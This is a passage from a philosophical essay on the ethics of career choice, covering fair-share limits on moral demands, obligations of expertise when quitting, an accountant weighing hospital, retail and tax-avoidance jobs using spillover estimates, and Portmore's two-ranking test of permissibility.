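The maximalist figures assume that the helpers have nothing more useful to do. When only 20 people help, the maximalist view requires each of them to do five people's work, which Murphy thinks is unfair. Under his condition they can stop after 10 hours, but then most of the work the babies need remains undone.

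Gina has less freedom under Murphy's principle than under Cholbi's. Murphy limits how much can be morally required of a person, but within that limit she must do as much good as she can. If Gina's share amounted to two years of work she would rather not do, she would have to spend those two years where they did the most good, which might be at ChemStart. Cholbi requires only that her job make a large enough contribution, and the university job might do so without any sacrifice on her part.

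Cholbi and Murphy also disagree about what is wrong with the maximalist view. Cholbi thinks it both asks too much and is unfair. Murphy (2000), in *Moral Demands in Nonideal Theory*, dismisses the complaint about excessive demands as little more than a defence of the status quo. If a disaster were so great that everyone who could help would have to change careers, Murphy could not object that this asked too much of Gina, whereas Cholbi presumably would.

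The fair share view is hardest to defend when help is easy to give and others refuse. Two children are drowning in a pond, and two adults are standing beside it, so each adult's fair share is one rescue. One adult walks away. The other saves a child and could save the second just as easily. It would be monstrous for her to stop because she has done her share. She has a legitimate complaint against the adult who left, but the second child has done nothing to deserve being left to drown.

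A defender of fair shares might reply that the limit applies only to general efforts to improve the world, and that nearby emergencies have their own rules. Pummer gives an example that makes this reply hard to accept. Someone is drowning thousands of miles away, and we can press a button to put a lifebuoy within their reach. Many others could help, including the governments responsible for doing so, but they will not. Pummer thinks we must press the button even if it requires a significant sacrifice, and it is hard to see why distance should matter.

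*Give Till It Hurts?* also calls Murphy's approach flawed, and DiGiovanni argues in *Against Collective Consequentialism* that an appeal to fairness does not adequately answer the charge that consequentialism demands too much. Whether the maximalist view is unfair is itself open to question, since it applies the same rule to everyone. If one person ends up doing five people's work, it is the other four who have treated her unfairly.

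A limit on each person's total sacrifice would handle the pond case better than a limit based on shares. Pummer suggests that the sacrifices a person could make, or will make, over her whole life strengthen her permission to refuse another one now. An hour spent saving a stranger is a small loss, but a lifetime of such hours would leave her with no life of her own. On this approach, the adult at the pond must save the second child because doing so would do little more than get her clothes wet. Gina can more plausibly refuse decades of lobbying, but refusing a short spell of it is harder to justify, especially if she has never given up much for anyone. Pummer leaves open whether a miser who could make sacrifices, but never will, can claim the same permission as a generous person.

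Cholbi adds that people who cannot find a job that lets them do their share should make up for it by volunteering or giving to charity. But if volunteering can replace useful work for them, it should do so for anyone. Gina could then take a harmless but pointless job and do her fair share at weekends. That may be acceptable, but it means the fair share view concerns a person's whole life and gives rather little guidance about which job she should choose.

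### Leaving a useful job

Suppose that Gina accepts ChemStart's offer, becomes very good at lobbying and then wants to leave. It may seem obvious that someone who was free to refuse a job is also free to give it up. Carbonell thinks this is a mistake. She accepts Life Path Freedom, which lets people choose a career that is not the morally best one, and sets beside it two other common beliefs:

- **Quit at Any Time.** Other things being equal, a person may leave her career whenever she likes, even for a morally worse one.
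- **Burden of Expertise.** People have some moral obligations because of what they know or can do.

These two beliefs conflict, because a person whose skills oblige her to use them can't be free to stop whenever she likes. Life Path Freedom could hold on its own, but it would be worth much less if a person who chose a very useful career could never leave it.

Jimmy, the nursing-home aide, wants to leave his job to play online poker. The phrase "other things being equal" sets aside objections unrelated to the value of the work, such as his duties to his children and to the patient in front of him. Carbonell asks whether Jimmy may leave simply because he prefers poker, when nursing is the morally better career.

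To show that expertise can create obligations, she describes a commuter who sees a man collapse on a railway platform and doesn't know how to help. Later that day the commuter takes a resuscitation course, and when another man collapses on the way home, the commuter must help. The man's life was already a very strong reason to help, and the commuter's new knowledge supplied the condition that had been missing for an obligation.

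Carbonell applies the same reasoning to Roz, a 39-year-old surgeon who repairs a rare heart defect in children. Roz is the best surgeon in her region, and without her some children might die on the way to distant hospitals. She isn't burnt out, but she would like to do a doctorate in French literature. Carbonell thinks Roz must stay. Nobody would have called her selfish for studying French literature from the start, but her colleagues could fairly blame her for leaving now.

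Carbonell resolves the conflict by replacing the freedom to quit at any time with a principle she calls Quitting Without Blame. Once someone's expertise has given her obligations, she may leave if she deals with her immediate duties and then either moves to work that does roughly as much good or makes sure that a comparable person takes over. Roz could therefore finish the operations on her list and leave the same day to run a children's health programme. If she wants to write a book on French literature that a few dozen people will read, she has to find another surgeon first. Serious threats to her health, finances or family could also release her, as could a stronger duty, such as caring for a gravely ill child.

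The principle may require very little of Jimmy. If other aides are easy to find, he can give notice, help train his successor and go back to poker. If the home is badly short of staff, he may have to stay longer. He could also meet the condition about equally useful work by winning a lot at poker and giving the money away, though few players could count on that.

It seems excessive to make workers responsible for finding their own replacements. Hospitals employ people to recruit surgeons, and Roz has no power to appoint one. A more reasonable rule would require her to give long notice and help with the search, but allow her to leave even if it fails. Carbonell recognises that her principle is demanding, and that one could weaken the Burden of Expertise instead. Roz's skill would then give her a strong moral reason to stay, but not always an obligation. This seems more plausible, because Carbonell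 does not think a gifted student does wrong by turning down medical school, even though the children need a surgeon just as much in that case.

Carbonell's principle might also discourage people from acquiring valuable skills. A medical student who suspects that she will want a different life at 40 would have a reason to avoid rare and urgent specialties. Carbonell protects people who are still learning by denying that anyone must acquire a skill merely because it would later oblige them to help. She also holds that partly trained people have such obligations only if no fully trained person is available and helping would not prevent them from finishing their training. But these limits do not protect a qualified surgeon, and a student can foresee the obligations she would have once she qualified.

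Carbonell also disagrees with the fair share view about people who refuse to help. She thinks Roz's obligation need not weaken because other qualified surgeons are shirking theirs. It is enough that she can do the work and nobody else has come forward. This view fits the drowning children case, and it affects Gina even before she starts work. Carbonell thinks obligations of expertise can begin with a qualification such as a degree, so if none of Gina's classmates would lobby for the drug, her freedom to refuse would already be in doubt. If one of them is willing and able, Gina can go to the university or, if she has already joined ChemStart, hand over her contacts and leave.

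## The accountant in an ordinary firm

Gina could help save hundreds of babies a year by taking a particular job, but most people never get an offer like that. Nadia, a newly qualified accountant, has offers from a hospital, a chain of clothes shops and a tax consultancy. Few people would call accounting either harmful or especially virtuous, so if moral reasons bear on Nadia's choice, they probably bear on most people's.

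### Three posts in one career

The hospital wants Nadia to prepare budgets and look for savings. The retailer wants her to run the payroll, pay suppliers and prepare the annual accounts. The tax consultancy wants her to design schemes that let rich clients pay much less tax without breaking the law. She could do any of these jobs with the same training.

Some legal ways of reducing tax are harmless. An accountant who tells a client to claim tax relief on a pension is helping him do something the government encourages. Aggressive avoidance follows the letter of the law to defeat its purpose. *A Bit Rich* (2009), a report by the New Economics Foundation, a British think tank, quotes an adviser whose client sold a business for over £1.2 million and paid only £8,000 in tax. When people avoid tax in this way, others have to pay more or the government has less to spend.

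Nadia could do harm even in the hospital job, which sounds the most useful, if she counts the wrong things. Suppose the managers ask her whether to cut a cleaner's post. A full-time cleaner cost about £13,000 a year at the New Economics Foundation's figure of £6.26 an hour. The foundation also cites a medical study estimating that one extra cleaner prevented five to nine patients from being infected with MRSA, a bacterium that resists many antibiotics. At £9,000 per infection, that saved £45,000 to £81,000 a year. The foundation advises caution about the study, but even if the true saving were half as large, cutting the post would lose the hospital money and make patients ill.

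Even the retailer might ask Nadia to make a small supplier wait three months for money it needs now. So she has to find out what each employer would expect of her, as well as what it sells.

### The good that ordinary work does

The retailer's customers choose to buy its coats, and someone who pays £60 for a coat but would have paid £90 is £30 better off. The shops could not go on selling coats for long if nobody paid the suppliers or noticed that a branch was losing money, so Nadia would be helping these customers even though she would never meet them. Her taxes would help pay for schools and hospitals, and her wages might support a child or an elderly parent.

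A simple calculation shows how much of this benefit goes to other people. Let *v* be what her work is worth to her employer and its customers, *w* her pay before tax, *t* the tax she pays on it, and *e* the effect of her work on everyone else. Other people then gain

(*v* − *w*) + *t* + *e*.

Suppose her work is worth £50,000 a year to the retailer, she earns £45,000 and pays £10,000 in tax, and nobody else is affected. Other people then gain £15,000 a year, of which £5,000 goes to the retailer and £10,000 is tax.

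If employers compete for accountants, they will raise her wage until it is close to *v*. She then receives nearly everything her work adds, and other people gain mainly from her taxes. So an ordinary worker can be very productive without benefiting others much. The £15,000 also does not measure the difference she makes by taking the job, because another accountant would probably take it and pay similar taxes if she did not.

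This is still a good answer to anyone who thinks only charity workers help others. It also gives Nadia a moral reason to do ordinary work well, because customers and colleagues rely on her.

### What prices leave out

The argument from prices works only if the people who pay for the work are the people it affects. Suppose that Nadia joins the tax consultancy, saves its clients £500,000 a year, earns £75,000 and pays £20,000 in tax. The government loses the £500,000, so the gain to other people is

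(£500,000 − £75,000) + £20,000 − £500,000 = −£55,000.

The loss equals her take-home pay, because everyone else has in effect paid her £55,000 to move money from the public to the clients. The consultancy's fees show that the clients value her work, but not that she has increased people's total wealth.

Prices also give more weight to the wants of the rich. A yacht owner might pay Nadia £2,000 to sort out his invoices, while a tenants' advice centre that will close without proper accounts can offer only £500. The owner offers more because he has more money, not because he needs her more. For the same reason, the £55,000 probably understates the harm done by the tax schemes, since a pound may do much more for a hospital patient than for someone who has just sold a business for a million.

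### Estimates of spillovers by profession

Economists call effects on people outside a transaction externalities, or spillovers. In *Taxation and the Allocation of Talent*, Lockwood, Nathanson and Weyl (2017) gathered estimates of spillovers from different professions to work out how governments should tax income. They concluded that high-paying professions tend to have negative spillovers and low-paying ones positive spillovers.

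The 2015 manuscript by Lockwood and colleagues gives these estimates for the United States in 2005:

| Profession | Share of all income | Spillover, as a share of all income | Spillover per dollar earned | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | 1.8% | +16.7% | +$9.28 | What people would pay for the longer lives that medical research makes possible |
| Teaching | 3.2% | +7.3% | +$2.28 | Extra earnings from schooling, minus teachers' pay |
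| Engineering | 3.9% | +0.6% | +$0.15 | Economic growth in countries with more engineering students |
| Law | 2.1% | −0.2% | −$0.10 | The same comparison for law students |
| Finance | 4.3% | −1.4% | −$0.33 | Extra fees that investors pay to try to beat the market |

For teaching, the researchers assumed that a year of schooling raises earnings by 10.5 per cent. Teachers receive 3.2 per cent of all income, which leaves 7.3 per cent for everyone else. For finance, they used the extra cost of paying managers to pick investments instead of buying a cheap fund that follows the market. They treated all of this extra cost as waste because share and bond prices had become no better at predicting companies' earnings since 1960, although the finance profession had grown enormously.

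A spillover of −$0.33 means that financiers add 67 cents to what society produces for each dollar they earn, so it does not imply that they do more harm than good. Teachers add $3.28 for each dollar they earn.

The figures depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions, and the researchers call them "highly uncertain". If they measured only what university research adds to the profits of nearby firms, the spillover from research would fall from 16.7 to 2.7 per cent of all income, or from $9.28 to $1.50 per dollar earned. They used a spillover of zero for managers, but another study implied −7.7 per cent, or about −$0.60 per dollar. The research figure also relies on willingness to pay, so it gives more weight to the lives of richer people.

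Accountants do not appear in the manuscript's lists of occupations for finance, law or business operations, so they seem to belong to the remaining 82 per cent of workers, whose spillover the researchers set at zero. Nadia can learn very little from that zero, because the researchers assumed that bargaining normally removes spillovers and entered zero wherever they found no clear evidence of one. They also entered zero for doctors outside research, although Lewis's estimates suggest that even one extra doctor does some good.

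They also assumed that all work within a profession has the same spillover per dollar. Their research category includes both historians and medical scientists, so they treated a dollar earned by a historian as having the same spillover as one earned by an immunologist. This may be acceptable for setting taxes, but Nadia has to choose between posts, and an average for accountants would hide the difference between the hospital and the tax consultancy.

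### The tax accountant who destroys £47

The New Economics Foundation looked at narrower jobs and reached far more dramatic results. It chose three low-paid and three high-paid jobs that it thought would illustrate the gap between pay and social value:

| Job | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Recycling worker | Creates £12 for every £1 of pay |
| Hospital cleaner | Creates over £10 for every £1 of pay |
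| Childcare worker | Creates £7 to £9.50 for every £1 of pay |
| City banker | Destroys £7 for every £1 of value created |
| Advertising executive | Destroys £11.50 for every £1 of value created |
| Tax accountant | Destroys £47 for every £1 of value created |

The last figure applies only to highly paid specialists who help companies and wealthy people to avoid tax. The foundation excluded everyday accountancy, which it said "may play an important social role", so its estimate concerns Nadia's offer from the consultancy and not the other two. It reached the figure as follows:

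1. Tax avoidance costs the British government about £25 billion a year.
2. For £21.4 billion a year, the government could provide universal childcare and parental leave, which would be worth £50 billion a year to society.
3. Britain has about 14,000 tax accountants who do this work, so each one costs society about £3.6 million a year.
4. The only value they create is their own salaries, which average about £75,000.
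5. Dividing the loss by the salary gives about 47.

The fourth step is the weakest, because it leaves out the clients, who keep £25 billion and pay the accountants' fees out of it. If that money counts at face value, tax avoidance destroys £50 billion and creates £25 billion, so the ratio falls from 47 to 2. If public spending is also worth only what it costs, the ratio falls to 1, and the only loss is the time of 14,000 skilled people who could have been doing something useful. Someone who thinks that £1,000 matters much less to a millionaire than to a poor family should choose a ratio above 1, but a ratio of 47 is right only if the clients' gains count for nothing.

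*A bit rich*, a reply from the Adam Smith Institute, a free-market think tank, objects that higher public spending had produced few improvements in services, and that people who earn money put it to productive use. This is a fair challenge to the assumption that the government would have spent the money on something worth more than twice its cost. But the institute offers no figures, and its claim about public spending is at least as sweeping as the assumption it attacks.

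The institute also argues that wages reflect scarce skills, since almost anyone could clean a hospital but few people understand complicated tax law. That explains why a tax accountant earns more than a cleaner, but it doesn't show that her work benefits anybody besides her clients, because a skilled forger may also be well paid. The institute is more convincing when it warns that paying people according to their social value would put workers in the wrong jobs, since wages have to attract people whose skills are in short supply. Nadia can accept this and still ask what her scarce skills would do for others.

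Other figures in the report have different problems. The foundation blamed a few thousand bankers with bonuses of over £1 million for the whole cost of the financial crisis to Britain. It credited each hospital cleaner with part of the value of the whole hospital, which is a poor measure of what one more cleaner would add. It gives advertising executives a cost-to-benefit ratio of 11.5, but its own figures of £1.2 million in costs and £370,156 in benefits for each executive produce a ratio of just over 3. The foundation says it did not aim for precision. Its calculations do include effects on people whom prices leave out, such as the patient who avoids an infection, but the ratios are too unreliable to rank careers.

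### Workers who think their own jobs are useless

Another approach is to ask workers themselves. *Socially Useless Jobs* (Dur and van Lent, 2019) used surveys of more than 100,000 workers in 47 countries between 1989 and 2015, and counted a job as socially useless if the worker disagreed with the statement "My job is useful to society." In the 2015 survey, which covered 37 countries, 8 per cent disagreed, about 75 per cent agreed, and the other 17 per cent were mostly undecided.

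About 77 per cent of these workers said it was important to have a job that was useful to society, and half of the workers who called their jobs useless were among them. People who wanted a useful job but thought theirs was useless were about half a point less satisfied on a seven-point scale, roughly the same difference that Dur and van Lent found for job security. Taking wages into account hardly changed this result, so employers do not seem to pay extra for useless work, though they may for work that people consider immoral.

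Public-sector workers were about six percentage points less likely than private-sector workers to call their jobs useless, and almost no firefighters or teachers did. Over 14 per cent of finance managers called their jobs useless, as did over 14 per cent of sales, marketing and public relations professionals. The share was almost as high among assemblers and machine operators, who may see only a small part of what they help to make.

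In *Bullshit Jobs* (2018), the anthropologist David Graeber had made the much bolder claim that economies had become "vast engines for producing nonsense". He held that many people do work so pointless that even they cannot justify it, though they have to pretend otherwise. He blamed an economy in which the rich make money by appropriating wealth instead of producing goods, then surround themselves with subordinates who hire subordinates of their own. He also thought that student debt pushes young graduates into such jobs.

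Soffia, Wood and Burchell (2021), in *Alienation Is Not ‘Bullshit’*, tested this theory with European surveys from 2005 to 2015. Graeber expected 20 to 50 per cent of jobs to be pointless and thought the number was rising fast. In the surveys, the share of workers who rarely or never felt they were doing useful work was low and falling. These workers were not concentrated in the groups Graeber predicted. He was right that feeling useless is associated with poor mental wellbeing.

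Graeber's figures depended heavily on a 2015 YouGov poll in which 37 per cent of British workers said that their job did not make a meaningful contribution to the world. As Soffia and colleagues point out, this is a high standard, since a job can be useful to customers or neighbours without contributing to "the world". In the international survey that same year, only 10 per cent of British workers said that their job was not useful to society.

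Graeber's claim that such jobs are multiplying also lacks support. The study by Dur and van Lent, with its 1989 and 2005 figures revised in a *Corrigendum*, found that the share of useless jobs was 12 per cent in 1989, 10 per cent in 1997 and 2005, and 8 per cent in 2015. The figures come from different sets of countries, but after allowing for this, the share was still 1.7 percentage points lower in 2015 than in 1989.

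Walo (2023), in *‘Bullshit’ After All?*, found more support for Graeber in American data, also from 2015. About 19 per cent of workers said they never or rarely felt useful. According to the University of Zurich, people in business, finance and sales were more than twice as likely as others to say this, and managers and office assistants were also more likely to say it. Walo found that alienation and bad working conditions mattered too.

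The figures for individual occupations are harder to reconcile with Graeber's theory. PsyPost's *New research validates bullshit jobs theory* reports that the share ranged from 4.6 per cent in education and libraries to 31.7 per cent in transport and moving goods. Yet shops would soon be empty if lorry drivers stopped work, and Graeber counted bus drivers among people with useful jobs. Drivers may feel useless because they work alone or their managers treat them badly.

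This is a serious problem for Graeber's assumption that workers are the best judges of whether their jobs have social value. A hospital accountant with a rude manager may feel useless even though the nurses rely on her to get paid. A tax consultant with grateful clients may feel very useful because she never meets the people who lose out through her work. If people in a job tell Nadia that nobody reads their reports, she should take that seriously, but she also needs to ask who would notice if they stopped writing them.

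### Is there a duty to contribute through work?

Even if ordinary jobs are mostly useful, Nadia may not have a duty to choose a useful one. The case for such a duty begins with what she receives. Farmers grow her food, drivers deliver it, and teachers and taxpayers gave her an education. If she can contribute but chooses not to, she takes advantage of people who do. William Perkins made a religious version of this argument, holding that people who work only for themselves abuse their calling.

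One reply is that Nadia pays for what she uses, so she owes the farmer nothing more once she has bought the bread. But she did not pay for her own schooling, and she cannot buy clean streets or a working legal system the way she buys bread. Payment also seems insufficient for a man who inherits a fortune and never does anything for anyone. Many people would say that he lives off others' work, even though he pays for everything he buys. Anyone who agrees must think that the duty requires effort as well as money.

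A duty to contribute need not be a duty to hold a paid job. A father who stays at home to look after a disabled son contributes a great deal, although nobody pays him. If we measured contribution only by wages, we would leave out this care, and housework too. The New Economics Foundation cites survey data in which people with low incomes spent 82 minutes more a day on housework than people with high incomes.

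The argument for contributing through a job is stronger for people who have one. A full-time worker spends most of her energy at work and develops her most valuable skills there. If Nadia spends 40 hours a week on something useless, she will struggle to make up for it in three hours on a Saturday. Cholbi's more general reason for taking others into account at work is that their lives are as real and important as our own and our work affects them.

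But Nadia can meet a duty to help others outside her job. She could keep a food bank's accounts in the evenings, which would use her training better than serving meals. If she gave away a tenth of her £45,000 salary from the retailer, the £4,500 would save roughly one life a year at Jeff Kaufman's figure of $5,000 per life. Few accountancy jobs are likely to do as much good. Cholbi's fair share view also allows people to make up for a less useful job by volunteering or giving. So there is no good case for a duty to contribute mainly through paid work, as long as people who say they will contribute elsewhere do.

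This reply does not answer an objection based on the duty not to harm people. If Nadia's tax schemes take money from public services, her evenings at the food bank do not make the schemes acceptable.

### How far Nadia's choice is morally indifferent

Nadia may take either the hospital job or the retail job without doing wrong, unless the maximalist view is true and morality requires her to take the more useful one. Her choice is therefore "morally indifferent" in the two weaker senses. It is not indifferent in the strict sense if, for example, she would save the hospital money that it would spend on patients. As with the optician's choice between city and country, that would be a moral reason to go there even if the retailer's higher pay outweighed it.

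The job at the tax consultancy may fail even the weakest test, which is whether it is permissible. Defenders say that people owe only the tax the law requires, and that legislators can close a loophole if they dislike it. Critics answer that the consultancy exists to find new loopholes faster than legislators can close them, and that people who cannot afford its advice bear the cost. The critics have the better case against schemes whose only purpose is to get around the law, but not against ordinary tax advice.

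| Sense of "morally indifferent" | Hospital or retailer | Tax consultancy | Two nearly identical retailers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The choice is permissible | Yes | Doubtful for aggressive schemes | Yes |
| Morality does not require it | Yes, unless the maximalist view is true | Yes | Yes |
| No moral reason bears on it | No | No | Yes |
| Non-moral reasons outweigh the moral ones | Possibly | Not if the work is wrong | No, because there are no moral reasons to outweigh |

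The retailers in the last column, like the optician's two shops in the same street, offer the kind of choice people usually mean when they call a career a matter of taste.

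## The philosophy graduate who could do more good elsewhere

Gina's case raised the question of whether morality requires anyone to take the more useful of two jobs. Someone who decides that it doesn't still has to choose between them. Lange's 2016 essay *Should You Switch to an Altruistic Career?* describes a person about to finish a doctorate in philosophy who can take either a research post at a prestigious university or a job helping people who are very badly off. She would strongly prefer to be a philosopher, but she recognises that she could do more good in the other job and that this gives her a strong moral reason to take it.

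Suppose the graduate is named Maya and the other job is with an aid organisation. She wants to know what she ought to do all things considered, that is, given all her moral and non-moral reasons.

### Moral reasons in an ordinary decision

The simplest approach is to treat Maya's choice like any other decision in which several things matter. If one university offered her a higher salary and another was in a nicer city, she would ask how much more she would earn, how much nicer the city was, and which difference mattered more. On this view, she should weigh the needs of the people she could help against her love of philosophy in the same way, because both bear on the single question of what to do.

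People often make such judgements. Chang (2004), in *All Things Considered*, gives the example of choosing between deep-sea diving, which is exciting, and selling car insurance, which is secure. Someone might judge diving the better career all things considered, even though it is less secure. Moral reasons can be weighed in the same kind of judgement. In Chang's *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, a marathon runner is leading with a mile to go when she sees a stranger drowning in a pond. She has more reason to stop than to win the race, even though she doesn't care about morality and nobody will find out if she runs on.

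The runner has a reason to save the stranger whether or not she wants to, so weighing that reason against others does not make it a matter of taste. Moral reasons also vary in importance. If Maya's aid work would help people only slightly more than her research would, her love of philosophy could easily outweigh the difference. If it would save hundreds of lives, she would need a much better reason to refuse. Telling her that morality matters more than enjoyment is therefore about as useful as telling her that salary matters more than location, because she needs to know how much of each is at stake.

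### Do moral requirements override everything else?

Many people would object that morality is not just one consideration among others. If Maya had promised the aid organisation that she would start in September, she could hardly break her promise on the ground that she would enjoy research more. Dorsey (2012), in *Against the Supremacy of Morality*, separates three claims about what follows when morality requires an act:

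- **Authority.** There is some reason to do it.
- **Permission.** There is enough reason to justify doing it.
- **Supremacy.** Reason requires it too, so nobody is ever justified, all things considered, in doing wrong.

Supremacy is the only view on which moral requirements override everything else, but it doesn't imply that Maya should take the aid job unless morality requires her to. If the aid job is morally better but optional, she can still weigh her moral reasons against her non-moral ones. To decide without weighing them, she would need the much stronger claim that any moral reason, however slight, overrides any number of non-moral ones. That claim is hard to believe, because she would then have to give up philosophy for work that did only a tiny amount more good.

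Dorsey argues against Supremacy with the case of Andrea, who is choosing between a distant private college and a state university near home. Her younger sibling has died, her parents are devastated, and she could comfort them without giving up much by living at home. She wants to go away for her own sake, and Dorsey thinks she is justified in leaving even if she is morally required to stay. He also thinks Fred Astaire's dance to "Puttin' on the Ritz" was good enough to justify the five gruelling weeks Astaire spent preparing it, even if he should morally have been attending to his family or to people in need.

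A defender of Supremacy can agree that Andrea is justified and conclude that morality never required her to stay. Dorsey replies that we can be confident she is justified before we work out what morality requires. But our confidence may be evidence about what morality requires, so her case does not settle the dispute.

The best argument for Supremacy concerns blame. Portmore presents it in his review of Dorsey's 2016 book, *The Limits of Moral Authority*. People who knowingly break a moral requirement without an excuse deserve blame, and nobody deserves blame for doing what she had good enough reason to do. It follows that nobody has good enough reason to break a moral requirement. Dorsey accepts the second premise but denies that moral requirements are necessarily connected with blame in this way. Portmore asks what else would distinguish them from the requirements of etiquette.

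He has a point. If Maya's friends agreed that she had good enough reason to choose research, it would be odd for them to blame her for choosing it. But Maya could also use the argument to defend herself, because if her personal reasons are strong enough to justify taking the research post, then morality cannot require her to take the aid job.

### Sidgwick's dualism and Copp's denial

All of this assumes that Maya can weigh her own interests against other people's. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century English philosopher, doubted it. He found two principles equally reasonable: that each person should seek her own greatest happiness, and that she should seek the greatest happiness for everyone. Hambly (2024), in *Non-Conceptual Normative Pluralism and the Dualism of Practical Reason*, quotes his explanation that a human being is both "a whole in himself, and a part of a larger whole". A person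 can reasonably want different things under each description.

Sidgwick called this the dualism of practical reason. According to *The Dualism of the Practical Reason* (2008), it means that when the two principles conflict, we have no stronger reason to follow one than the other, and reason cannot tell us what to do. Sidgwick thought only a just God could prevent such conflicts. Brink (1988), in *Sidgwick's dualism of practical reason*, finds two ways to read him. The principles may be rival theories of morality, or one may be true of morality and the other of what is rational for an individual. Brink thinks the second was Sidgwick's considered view. On that reading, if research would make Maya happier, the aid job would be the moral choice and the research post the rational one.

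Maya's reasons do not quite fit Sidgwick's scheme, since she might want to do philosophy even if it made her less happy. The contemporary philosopher David Copp states the problem in broader terms. Copp (2009), in *The Ring of Gyges*, asks whether morality overrides self-interest or self-interest overrides morality. His title refers to Plato's story of a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to take the king's wife, life and throne. Copp answers that neither overrides the other. When they conflict, he writes in a passage that Case (2016) quotes in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, there is "no fact as to what a person ought simpliciter to do". ("Simpliciter" means without qualification.)

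Copp thinks the question "What ought I to do?" is incomplete, like asking whether a knife is better than a spoon without saying for what. In his view, Maya can find out which job is morally better and which is better for her, but no further standpoint has the authority to rank these answers, so once she has them she can only choose.

### Replies to Copp

The most common reply appeals to lopsided choices. Chang observes that it seems better to save a drowning baby than to keep an expensive pair of Italian shoes dry, even when we count both morality and self-interest. She adds that Sidgwick gave no argument that such comparisons were impossible, but couldn't see how to make them. Hambly discusses an example of Roger Crisp's in which you must walk through one of two doors. One will give you a twinge in your leg, and the other will give a stranger an agonising electric shock but leave you unharmed.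 It seems plain that you ought to accept the twinge, but on Copp's view, we can't say so without adding "morally".

Mathea Slåttholm Sagdahl, whose 2022 book defends a view like Copp's, replies that letting the stranger suffer would usually be bad for you as well. You might feel guilty, and a person callous enough to do it would probably have a worse life. Morality and self-interest would then favor the same act, and she can accept that you ought to do something "all things considered" if this means only that every standpoint recommends it. Hambly objects that her reply depends on a particular view of what makes a life go well. If only pleasure matters, a callous person who is never found out may lose nothing.

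Sagdahl's view also has trouble with higher stakes. She imagines someone who must pay $200,000 or let everyone in the Falkland Islands die, and suggests that either choice might be reasonable because the financial loss is so large. Case asks what she would say if the price were $3,000. Most people would still feel that loss, but it would be absurd to say that neither choice is more reasonable.

Case also argues from choices in which one option is good both morally and for the person choosing. Suppose Maya gets a third offer, from an institute that studies poverty, where the work would be as enjoyable as philosophy and do as much good as the aid job. The institute is morally no better than the aid organisation, and no better for Maya than the university. Yet she obviously ought to choose it. This "ought" comes from neither standpoint alone, so there must be a way of counting both together.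 Copp could reply that only the institute is tied for best from both standpoints. That is true, but it gives Maya a reason to choose the institute only if both standpoints count towards one decision.

According to Portmore, Dorsey replies that "What ought I to do?" makes sense if we stop treating morality and self-interest as independent authorities. Both supply considerations, and practical reason, a separate standpoint, determines what those considerations require. According to Hambly, Derek Parfit thought that we don't even need a neutral standpoint and can compare impartial reasons with personal ones from our actual point of view, much as Maya already does when she lies awake thinking about the two jobs.

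Hambly also points out that a person belongs to a family, a nation and a species, each with its own point of view. If each one produced reasons that we could not compare with the rest, hardly any decision would have an answer. Sagdahl needs to explain why only the individual and the universal points of view produce such reasons.

These replies make a good case that some comparisons between morality and self-interest have answers, but they don't show that all of them do. Maya's choice is much closer than the one between a baby and a pair of shoes. Chang points out that a comparison can be hard without being impossible, since it can be difficult to rank two philosophers for talent even when talent is all that matters. Some careers may still be impossible to compare.

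### Portmore's two rankings

Portmore accepts Supremacy and uses it to limit what morality can demand. Portmore, in *Précis*, a summary of his 2011 book *Commonsense Consequentialism*, says that he used to be a utilitarian but could not reconcile that view with the idea that people always have decisive reason to do what morality requires. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If morality requires someone to do something, she has decisive reason to do it.
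2. Personal reasons are sometimes strong enough that she lacks decisive reason to do what would be morally best.
3. In those cases, morality does not require her to do what would be morally best.

To support the second step, Portmore, in *Consequentialism*, imagines a world in which everyone is already happy. Scientists could drain all his blood to make a drug that would give each of the other eight billion and one people one tiny unit of pleasure. His death would deprive him of exactly eight billion units, so the total would rise by one. Utilitarianism requires him to die for that one unit, but he thinks he has at least as much reason to refuse as to agree.

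Some utilitarians agree that he could reasonably refuse but insist that morality still requires the sacrifice, so they reject the first step. This makes moral requirements much less important, because a person could be doing wrong and have no decisive reason to stop.

If Portmore is right, Maya's love of philosophy can do more than compete with a moral requirement. It can prevent her moral reason from becoming a requirement at all. He proposes this test:

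*An option is permissible if and only if no alternative is supported both by more moral reason and by more reason all things considered.*

This requires two rankings of the options, one by moral reasons alone and one by all reasons together. An option is wrong only if a single alternative ranks above it in both.

Portmore illustrates a simple version of the idea with Edouard, who has $3,000 a month to spare. Giving $1,000 to charity would produce 7 units of welfare for him and 10 for others. Giving everything would produce −1 for him and 20 for others. Suppose his own welfare counts ten times as much as that of others in the overall ranking. Giving $1,000 then scores 10 + 70 = 80, and giving everything scores 20 − 10 = 10. Edouard may give everything, because nothing would do more for others. He may also give $1,000, because the only options that would do more for others score lower overall.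 But he may not choose an option that produces 2 units for him and 4 for others, because giving $1,000 is better for everyone.

Oddly, morality can then permit a generous choice that is a mistake all things considered. Portmore's example is someone with a migraine who gives her last two aspirins to a person with a mild headache. She does nothing morally wrong, and her act is admirable, but she has more reason to take the aspirins herself. Maya's friends might say the same if she gave up philosophy for a job that did only a little more good.

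### Three careers and one weight

An invented example shows how the two rankings apply to careers. Suppose that Maya also has a lucrative offer to sell weapons to any warlord who can pay, and that she gives each career a moral score and a personal score:

| Career | Moral score | Personal score |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 2 | 8 |
| Aid work | 7 | 4 |
| Arms dealing | −10 | 10 |

Let *w*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight of the moral score, so that the personal score has a weight of 1 − *w*. Each career's total is

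*w* × moral score + (1 − *w*) × personal score.

This comes to 8 − 6*w* for research, 4 + 3*w* for aid work and 10 − 20*w* for arms dealing. Arms dealing has the highest total when *w* is below 1/7 (about 0.14), research when *w* is between 1/7 and 4/9 (about 0.44), and aid work when *w* is above 4/9.

Portmore's test uses the moral scores for one ranking and the totals for the other:

| *w* | Research | Aid work | Arms dealing | Highest total | What Maya may choose |
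|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 4.3 | 8.0 | Arms dealing | Any of the three |
| 0.3 | 6.2 | 4.9 | 4.0 | Research | Research or aid work |
| 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.0 | Aid work | Aid work only |

At 0.3, Maya may choose aid work because no other career is morally better. She may also choose research, because only aid work is morally better and aid work has a lower total. She may not become an arms dealer, because research is better both morally and in total. At 0.5, aid work beats research in both rankings, so she must take the aid job, as the maximalist view also requires. At 0.1, no career has a higher total than arms dealing, so the test allows it.

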